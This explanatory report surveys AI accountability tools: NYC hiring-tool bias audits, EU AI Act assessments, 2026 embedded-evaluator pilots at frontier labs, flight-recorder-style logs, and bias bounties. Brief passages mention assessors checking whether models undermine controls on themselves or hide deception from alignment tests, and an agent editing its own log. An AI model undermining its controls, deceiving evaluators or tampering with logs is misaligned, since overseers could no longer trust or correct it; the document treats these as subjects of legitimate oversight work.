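The audits that employers published probably show better results than is typical of the tools on the market. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the study began.

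#### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is low. The later study also covered more audits.

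The data had more serious problems. An audit may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors generated this data with a random-number function. Random scores are about equal across groups whatever the real tool does, so such an audit contains no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the hiring-software company HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. A candidate reading one of these reports could not tell how the tool had treated that employer's applicants.

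Missing information about applicants can change the result too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

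Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law compares every group with the most-selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison. The rules also allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell study, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous people.

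For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth of candidates, and two groups can have equal shares above the median while one has nearly all the top scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

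Some auditors check more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, adds checks on the employer's governance and the tool's risks. This is more like an audit in the usual sense, with a list of criteria that a client can fail. But employers can still choose an auditor who checks only what the law requires.

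#### How the city enforced it

Enforcement depends on complaints, but rejected job candidates seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

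Local Law 144 borrowed the independent auditor and the annual report from finance, but it set no minimum score for passing and, in practice, lacked enforcement. It is also weak because whether it applies depends on the employer's own description of how it makes decisions. Still, the law produced figures about commercial hiring tools that nobody outside the companies had seen before, and researchers could find the faults in the audits only because employers had to publish them.

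### Audits under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, including of the algorithms that choose what users see. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it will not follow the auditor's recommendations. New York's law does not require a response to the audit.

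The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk system. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its own documentation and quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is required mainly for AI inside products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Self-assessment under the Act is close to the supplier's declaration of conformity that IBM's researchers favoured in 2018, except that a false declaration can now lead to a fine.

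New York requires an outside audit of hiring software but sets no standard for the tool, while the EU sets standards but lets the seller decide whether the tool meets them. Once the EU's postponed duties apply, an employer that sells and hires in both places will have an outside auditor's figures for New York and its own assessment against the EU's standards, but neither law will require an outsider to check the tool against a standard.

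### The pledges of 2026

New York's law and the high-risk rules were not designed for the companies that build the most capable models. In 2026 those companies began voluntarily promising outside scrutiny. The table distinguishes these promises from laws and completed audits, as of late November 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Law in force, with completed audits | Auditor hired by the employer |
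| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law adopted, duties not yet in force | Usually the company itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US Congress | Outside evaluators working inside AI companies |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | External auditor or evaluator |
| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | Pledge | Outside evaluators working inside the company |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Signed agreements, no completed assessment | Four outside organisations |

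In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or to whom they would report. The task force of 2020 was supposed to study much the same questions.

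OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named the first four assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are research groups that test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may interview |
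| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss bad behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access"; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

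Outside researchers had rarely had access of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. But critics thought the arrangement fell well short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve the members of the research teams, and that it could withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat, and that only two seemed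 to be allowed to talk to employees, who could tell them what they were missing.

OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for embedded assessment and that the company expected to deepen the arrangements. Assessors could also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The reply is fair for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right that the assessors are credible and the work is valuable, but that the programme does not meet the pledge.

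According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, readers of the final report should therefore be able to learn of the gap. Financial auditors can similarly state in their reports that a company did not give them enough evidence to form an opinion.

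Employees' willingness to talk may matter more than the written terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

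### Access, independence and standards

Most people who study AI auditing agree that these early arrangements are inadequate, but they differ on the remedy. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) drew on interviews and a survey of people who audit algorithms. It recommended compulsory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people a system may harm, and some form of accreditation for auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, because their effect depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after the audit.

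After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make audits of the most advanced AI effective and universal. It is in effect the task force that the 2020 report recommended nearly six years earlier.

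AVERI's launch coincided with a long paper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mostly examines one system and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information and covers the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.
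- Levels 3 and 4 take less and less on trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 audits for advanced AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies, but admit that nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4. OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. Assessors have more access than in earlier tests, but none looks at the whole company. The emphasis on assessing the whole company addresses one of the safety engineers' main complaints about AI research.

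#### How much should an auditor see?

The case for giving auditors deep access is that a company can otherwise choose what they find. The usual objection is that more access raises the risk of leaks, which is a real concern for AI because a stolen model could be dangerous. But other industries have dealt with similar problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that the public could get a redacted report while directors and sometimes regulators get the full one. Security therefore justifies controls on how auditors work more than it justifies letting the company select which employees they meet.

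Auditors also need continuing access, because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit. The 2026 paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Annual audits like New York's have no such provision, so an employer can rely on a year-old audit of software that its vendor has since altered.

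#### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the ordinary system, the auditors often reported that a factory met the standard when it did not. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

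An AI version would need someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. That arrangement should carry over to AI, but repeating the measurements may not, because two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again.

Another obstacle is that few people can assess the most advanced models, and many of them have already worked with the companies. Apollo, for example, had done joint research with OpenAI on the same kind of behaviour that it will now assess. Rules that excluded everyone with such ties might leave only auditors who knew too little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. OpenAI's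 protocols also have sections on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

The people who propose these rules have interests of their own. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably do many of the audits, helped write the 2026 paper. So did staff of the AI Underwriting Company, which also helped fund AVERI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and lists employees of leading AI companies among the donors. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. An insurer may even be a better funder of audits than an AI company, because it loses money if an audit misses a serious risk.

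#### Who should set the standards?

Without a standard, an auditor can describe a system but cannot fail it. New York's law has this problem, as do the embedded assessments, which investigate important questions but have no announced pass mark. The objection to fixed standards is that AI changes quickly and companies learn to satisfy the letter of a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want a standard process that lets auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. This is sensible, but it also gives lenient auditors more freedom, so somebody has to check their work.

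The proposed model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards with the government's approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, has warned that in schemes of this kind companies may capture the bodies that oversee them, and costly requirements may become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the group also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights. A company could then pass an audit on cyberattacks and biological weapons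 even if its model rejected qualified job applicants because of their race.

An overseer also needs staff who can recognise a bad audit. According to the Comptroller, New York's department did not use its official workbook for reviewing bias audits or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

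## Event logs modelled on flight recorders

Auditors can test an AI system before it goes wrong, but after an accident an investigator needs to know what the system was doing at the time. In aviation, much of that evidence comes from the flight data recorder, or black box.

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), early recorders stored little more than navigation data and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the autopilot's settings. A recorder runs continuously and keeps roughly the last 17 to 25 hours of data, overwriting anything older. Its case is strong enough to survive a crash.

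In aviation, an official investigator who works for neither the airline nor the manufacturer compares the flight recorder's data with documents and interviews. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) note in *Robot Accident Investigation* that the first national agency for air accidents dates from 1915, more than 40 years before the recorder. What investigators collect after a major accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, so people have less reason to hide mistakes.

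Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), and Winfield's team published a draft standard for it in 2022. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails for AI in safety-critical uses. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed basing audits of highly automated systems on audit trails, risk assessments and compliance with local rules.

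| | What it logs | Who holds the log | Protection against tampering | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Flight measurements and control settings | The aircraft carries it; investigators take it after an accident | Sealed unit, independent investigators | Official investigators |
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Sensor readings, movements, commands, decisions | Not specified | A checksum, which detects accidental damage | Not specified |
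| Audit trail (Brundage and colleagues) | Steps in design, training, testing and operation | The developer | Left to future standards | Auditors and regulators |
| Audit trail (Falco and colleagues) | Operating data that each industry selects | Not specified | Not specified | Auditors, insurers, courts and agencies; the public, if anonymous |

The AI proposals are fairly detailed about what to log but vague about who should keep the logs, and custody is a large part of what makes a flight recorder trustworthy.

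### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka called their recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed what researchers still had to work out about such recorders, including which data to record, how often, and how to protect the privacy of people near the robot.

The 2022 draft covers some of this. By default, a robot would log its movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image about every ten seconds, and a user's commands as they arrive. It can also log each decision with a reason. In one example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". The same record shows higher readings from two of its eight infrared sensors, so an investigator could check the reason against those readings.

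However, nearly every field that describes what the robot did is optional, including the decision. This is understandable, since robots have different parts, but a manufacturer could follow the standard and leave out the most useful information. The draft also sets no minimum storage. At one record every two seconds, a full day takes 43,200 records. The draft's example recorder contains 400, which would cover less than 14 minutes.

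The protection against tampering is weak. Each record ends with a checksum, a number that the software calculates from the rest of the record. If a fault corrupts the record, the checksum no longer matches, but a person who edits the record can calculate a new one. A digital signature would be harder to fake if the robot's owner and manufacturer did not have the key. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, but this is meant to stop the recorder from affecting the robot, not to prevent tampering.

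A checksum also cannot show that a record was correct when it was written. In the draft's sample log, a command to start moving again has the same timestamp as the earlier command to stop, which is more than ten seconds too early. This is surely a copying mistake, but the checksum of such a record would still match.

#### What the log missed in Rose's flat

The 2020 paper uses an invented accident to show how an investigation might work. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and the robot that should call for help does nothing. The investigators find in the log that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. It had repeatedly asked Rose aloud for help with the connection, but she probably did not understand these requests. The log contains no entry for the fall, because the robot never detected it.

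The investigators learn the rest from people. A cleaner says she wipes the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires. This has almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it used the same hub and would not have worked anyway. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection and sending connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

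Winfield and colleagues suggest a team made up of three independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. In 2020 no agency existed to appoint such a team for a robot like Rose's, so her family would have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

Researchers have built and tested versions of the ethical black box for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to stage a fall like Rose's with an actor. The people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would not know about the accident beforehand, and an outside team would have one day to work out what had happened.

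### Audit trails and IEC 61508

Brundage and colleagues described an audit trail that would cover more than a flight recorder does. It could begin when somebody defines the problem that a system should solve and end with the analysis of an accident. It could include code changes, logs of training runs and all of the model's outputs. They cited as precedents both flight recorders and IEC 61508, a general safety standard that many industries, including nuclear power, require.

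The traceability they had in mind resembles that of the internal-audit framework. A chain of documents leads from each safety requirement through the software design to the tests, so an assessor can follow it and find a requirement that nobody tested. The chain shows what engineers intended and how they checked it, which has little to do with a flight recorder's job of storing what a machine did. With machine learning, the chain breaks at the design, the same problem that internal auditors face.

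Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to develop an audit-trail standard with industry and academia and to publish it free of charge. Their recommendation took its purpose from IEC 61508 but did not specify a method. They mentioned resistance to tampering as one of several things to weigh against efficiency and completeness.

### Learning or blame?

Winfield and Jirotka helped write the 2021 paper, as did a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Falco and colleagues accept that a log is not an investigation, and they want independent agencies as well as recorders. They expect the logs' contents to vary by industry. A medical device, for instance, should record every keypress along with its sensor data. Financial firms already record each trade, but may also need to record how a program contributed to the decision.

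They also want companies to publish anonymous data on accidents and near misses. This goes further than aviation, where companies choose whether to disclose individual reports and the public sees only some analysis of the combined data.

Falco and colleagues expect insurers and courts to enforce the audits. An insurer would use the audit trail to work out who was responsible for an accident, a use that aviation keeps out of its safety investigations. A company that expects its log to be used in a lawsuit has a good reason to record as little as possible. Falco and colleagues partly address this problem by suggesting that courts could support a scheme like workers' compensation, which pays victims without proof of fault. Without such a scheme, it would be hard to explain to Rose's family why only engineers could use the robot's log.

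### The recorder in automated cars

The clearest case of legal adoption is UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on motorways and similar roads while the driver stays ready to take over. Every car with such a system must have a recorder. The version of the text from UNECE, the UN commission that publishes these rules, requires an entry whenever any of the following happens:

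- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it;
- the system asks the driver to take over;
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends;
- the car detects a collision;
- the car or the system has a severe failure.

Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason from a fixed list. Investigators must also be able to identify which software version was running. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard crash tests, and anyone with the right equipment can read them through the car's ordinary diagnostic port. This improves on the situation Winfield and colleagues described in 2020, when investigators of automated-car crashes needed the manufacturer's help to get data from its own type of logger.

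The regulation also bars the automated system from starting unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car must prompt the driver to take over. None of the three research proposals has a rule like this.

The regulation requires only "adequate protection against manipulation", which the manufacturer has to demonstrate to a testing body before the car goes on sale. National law governs access to the entries. When storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the text, UN experts were considering a minimum of 2,500 entries, enough for about six months of use.

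#### A car hands back control

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h towards roadworks. It asks the driver to take over, she grabs the wheel, and the car hits a barrier. The log might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10 | Request to take over | Unplanned event |
| 14:05:16 | System off | Driver overrode the steering |
| 14:05:18 | Collision detected | – |

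An investigator can tell from this that the automated system was driving until shortly before the crash, that it asked for help, and that the driver responded. But each recorded time may be wrong by up to a second, so the driver could have taken from four to eight seconds to respond.

If a car hands control to its driver two seconds before hitting a barrier, the log will record that the driver was in control, but it cannot show whether two seconds were enough to avoid the crash. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator is blamed for a failure that was largely outside her control. A log that records mainly who was driving could make this more likely.

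The log also cannot show why the car requested help only about 130 metres before the barrier, because three different failures would produce the same entries. Low sun may have hidden the warning signs from the camera. The model may have detected the signs but followed the old lane markings, or it may have recognised the roadworks but wrongly classified them as passable.

Camera images would help, but the car would have to save them often. At the ten-second interval in the robot standard, the car would travel about 167 metres between images, and the whole eight-second accident could fall between two of them. With enough images, engineers could rerun the same software version on them, then edit out the glare and check whether the model detected the signs sooner. If it did, the glare was probably one of the causes. Winfield and colleagues likewise recommend that investigators of robot accidents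 ask whether an event would still have happened without a suspected cause.

This test would still not explain why the model performs poorly in glare. To find out, the engineers would need the development records that Brundage and colleagues wanted. If those records showed that the training data contained hardly any images of roadworks in low sun, the engineers could retrain the model with more of them to see whether it improved.

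A learned model has no line of code like the "obstacle detected" condition that can make a robot turn in a program people wrote. If such a model drives the car, other software has to produce any reason the car logs for its actions, and that reason may be wrong. Brundage and colleagues warned that tools for explaining AI could create unjustified trust in this way.

The UN's aims seem to have become more modest. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation of the UN working group's task, described data that could establish "the cause of any crash". A later meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives the main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. According to the report, people may use the data to decide liability, but this is not the goal. The narrower purpose fits what the recorder stores much better.

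By June 2025, 59 countries and other parties were applying the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). They can still differ on access and storage. In the UK, for example, VCA, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, asks each manufacturer to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe work on a recorder for more capable automated vehicles, to provide data for investigating incidents and monitoring safety.

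### Logging duties beyond cars

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, once the postponed high-risk duties apply. The Act covers products as different as medical devices and hiring software, so a list of events as specific as the one for cars would be hard to write. For hiring software, a useful log would include the application, the score, the software version and any recruiter's decision to overrule the score. Keeping the log for longer would help a rejected candidate challenge the decision, but it would also increase the privacy risk to everyone whose personal data the log contains.

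AI agents, which carry out tasks by running software, can leave detailed logs of commands and messages. Investigators used such logs to study the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log, so a company has to store the log where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

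## Bounties for finding bias and safety faults

A bounty pays outsiders to look for faults, so it can reveal them earlier than an event log, which helps to explain a failure that has already happened. Software companies have paid for reports of security flaws since the 1990s, and in 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety faults.

### How a security bounty works

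Suppose the photo-booth company lets customers download their pictures from its website, and a stranger notices that she can download other people's pictures too. If the company runs a bounty, its published policy tells her the following:

- Scope: which products she may test, and which faults count.
- Legal protection: a promise, known as safe harbour, that the company will not take legal action against people who keep to the rules.
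- Severity: how the company rates a fault. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the fault and how much damage would follow.
- Payment: how much a fault of each severity earns.
- Disclosure: when she may tell the public. Researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair the fault first.

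For example, X (formerly Twitter) accepts only the first report of a flaw in its security bounty program. The reporter must show that the flaw affects security and may not publish it before X closes the report.

Bounties can be cheap because the company pays for results rather than time. The security firm Sophos has paid $599,695 for 1,343 flaws since it opened its programme to the public in December 2017, or about $447 each, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Roughly four in five of the 7,091 reports it received earned nothing, although many of those were presumably duplicates or mistakes.

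### Why bias is harder to price

Now suppose the stranger finds that the booth's smile detector misses more smiles among older customers. Security staff know how to rate how serious the leak of pictures is, but they have no agreed scale for the missed smiles. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a moderate problem for all older people is worse than a severe one for a much smaller group.

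Faults in AI systems are also harder to repair than security holes, and sometimes nobody knows how to fix them. An engineer can probably close a hole in a website within days, but a biased smile detector may need new photographs and further training, which could make it less accurate for other people.

Finally, the harm depends on who uses the model. Leaked private pictures are a problem for any company, but a smile detector that misses smiles is a nuisance in a photo booth and a serious problem if an employer uses it to score job interviews. The person who finds the fault may not know who the customers are.

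Brundage and colleagues had an answer to the problem of repairs. They suggested that a company could pay for information about a fault it cannot fix, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a model's limits. On the rest they mostly listed what a pilot would have to work out:

- how much to pay for faults of different scale and severity;
- how to invite and judge submissions;
- how to disclose the findings promptly;
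- how users of a finished product can report a problem;
- how to handle reports and deploy fixes;
- how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into badly specified tasks.

The argument for bounties was that people who noticed bias in a product often could report it only to the press or on social media. Brundage and colleagues did not claim that a bounty could prove a system safe, because some faults are too hard to find and too few people might take part.

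### Twitter's contest of 2021

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically to fit its timeline, around the point where a model predicted people would look first. In September 2020 a white doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that the cropping program favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) describes how users then spent the weekend running their own tests. Kayser-Bril recalls in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that, in one test, the program kept cutting Barack Obama out of a picture that also showed a white politician.

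Twitter's own researchers confirmed that the model favoured women and people with lighter skin. In May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones. It then invited the public to look for further harms in a contest that ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and Jutta Williams organised the contest.

According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), entrants received the model and the code that turned its prediction into a crop. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for security bounties, could enter. One of the four judges, Ariel Herbert-Voss, is also listed as an author of the 2020 report. Twitter kept the contest separate from its permanent security bounty and warned that it would close any bias report sent to the security bounty as "Not Applicable".

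#### The scoring rubric

The organisers found the scoring rubric the hardest part to write. It had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody had thought of. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), each entry earned points for the type of harm it demonstrated. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that required doctored ones, and insulting, stereotyping or under-representing a group earned more than damaging someone's reputation, mental health or finances.

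The judges then multiplied these points by further scores. An entry scored higher if the harm was severe, affected many users or involved more than one trait, such as race and age. The judges also considered how likely the harm was for ordinary pictures, and how little skill an attacker would need for doctored ones. They used the remaining multipliers to reward a well-argued method, clear evidence and creativity.

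Twitter's rubric was a serious attempt at the missing severity scale, but it gave higher scores to harms that affect more people. Researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that studies and campaigns against harm from algorithms, pointed out that this gives entrants less reason to look for bias against small groups, such as transgender people. They also wanted clearer definitions and better reasons for the weights. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so other organisers cannot see how the judges applied the rubric.

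#### What the entrants found

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries:

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | In pictures of several people, it rarely picked someone with white hair |
| Third | $500 | In memes, it favoured English over Arabic script |
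| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | A simple change to a picture prevents the cropping |

The winner, a doctoral student in computer science, used a counterfactual method, comparing a face with altered versions of itself. This makes it easier to see what the model responds to than comparing photographs of different people, who differ in many ways at once.

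The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, which uses the contest's categories of harm, tested the model on pictures of cheap and expensive things. The model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms. The report treats both results as possible class bias, though it is hard to say whom they would harm because they point in opposite directions.

Twitter spent $7,000 and waited a week to learn about biases in its automatic cropping involving age, disability and language, none of which had been central to the debate about race and gender. This is decent evidence that outsiders think of groups that a company's own staff overlook. The findings had little effect on the product because Twitter was already giving up automatic cropping. The company said it would use the rubric when assessing its models and look into its other algorithms.

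Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in early November the company laid off nearly all of the ethics team, including Chowdhury. Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bias bounty from the company. Its security bounty continued after the change of owner and name.

### A bounty that a program can judge

Twitter needed human judges for about 30 entries. A company that wanted to run a bounty all year round would need a cheaper way to evaluate them, and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed one. It works like this:

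1. An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group of cases, together with a model that makes fewer mistakes on that group.
2. The organiser's program tests both on labelled data that it has held back. It multiplies the group's share of all cases by the fall in the group's error rate.
3. If the result reaches a threshold, the program accepts the entry. From then on, the system uses the new model for the group and the old one for everyone else.
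4. The organiser can pay the entrant in proportion to the result.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of cases, and the new model lowers the group's error rate from 20% to 15%. The error rate across all cases then falls by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. This entry just qualifies if the threshold is 0.005.

Every accepted entry lowers the overall error rate by at least 0.005, and an error rate cannot fall below zero. The organiser can therefore accept at most 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 entries, even if the original model got everything wrong. For a model that starts with an error rate of 20%, the limit is 40. If the organiser pays $10,000 for each percentage point of improvement, improving that model would cost at most $200,000.

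These limits assume that the organiser knows the true error rates, but she can only estimate them from a sample. The version of the scheme that allows for this may accept improvements as small as half the threshold, so it can accept at most 400.

A better model shows that the fault can be fixed, though it may seem a lot to ask of a volunteer. A bounty that paid for high error rates alone would attract reports about blurred photographs, for example, which any model will handle badly. The better model also provides the repair, which was one of the main things missing from a bounty for bias.

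Overlapping groups complicate updates. If the system adopts a new model for older people and later another for men, older men will get the second model, which may be worse for them. The program checks for this after each change and, if necessary, returns a group to an earlier version of the system.

#### What the scheme assumes

The scheme's main limitation, as Globus-Harris and colleagues state, is that it can only find bias that shows up in the organiser's data. If the data contain an unrepresentative sample of older customers, or lack the information needed to judge their cases, no entry can reveal the problem. At best, an error rate that stays high despite many attempts to lower it suggests that the company needs better data.

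The bounty also works only if the labels are correct. It would not expose the worst fault in the health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, because entrants would earn money for predicting spending more accurately. Entrants also could not have submitted the winning finding from Twitter's contest, because there is no correct label for the most interesting face in a picture.

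Small groups are again at a disadvantage, because with a threshold of 0.005, a group that makes up 1% of cases qualifies only if its error rate falls by 50 percentage points. The organiser could lower the threshold, but would then need far more data to tell real improvements from luck. Even at 0.005, the paper's formula requires about 5.5 billion test cases if the organiser expects 1,000 entries and wants to be 95% sure that every verdict is right. That is a worst-case figure, but the largest dataset in the paper's experiments has fewer than 200,000 cases.

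In spring 2022, 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania, working in 36 teams, tried a simplified version on US census data. Those who combined their own ideas about groups with automatic searches did better than those who used only automatic searches. One of the best teams got 15 changes accepted and cut the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%.

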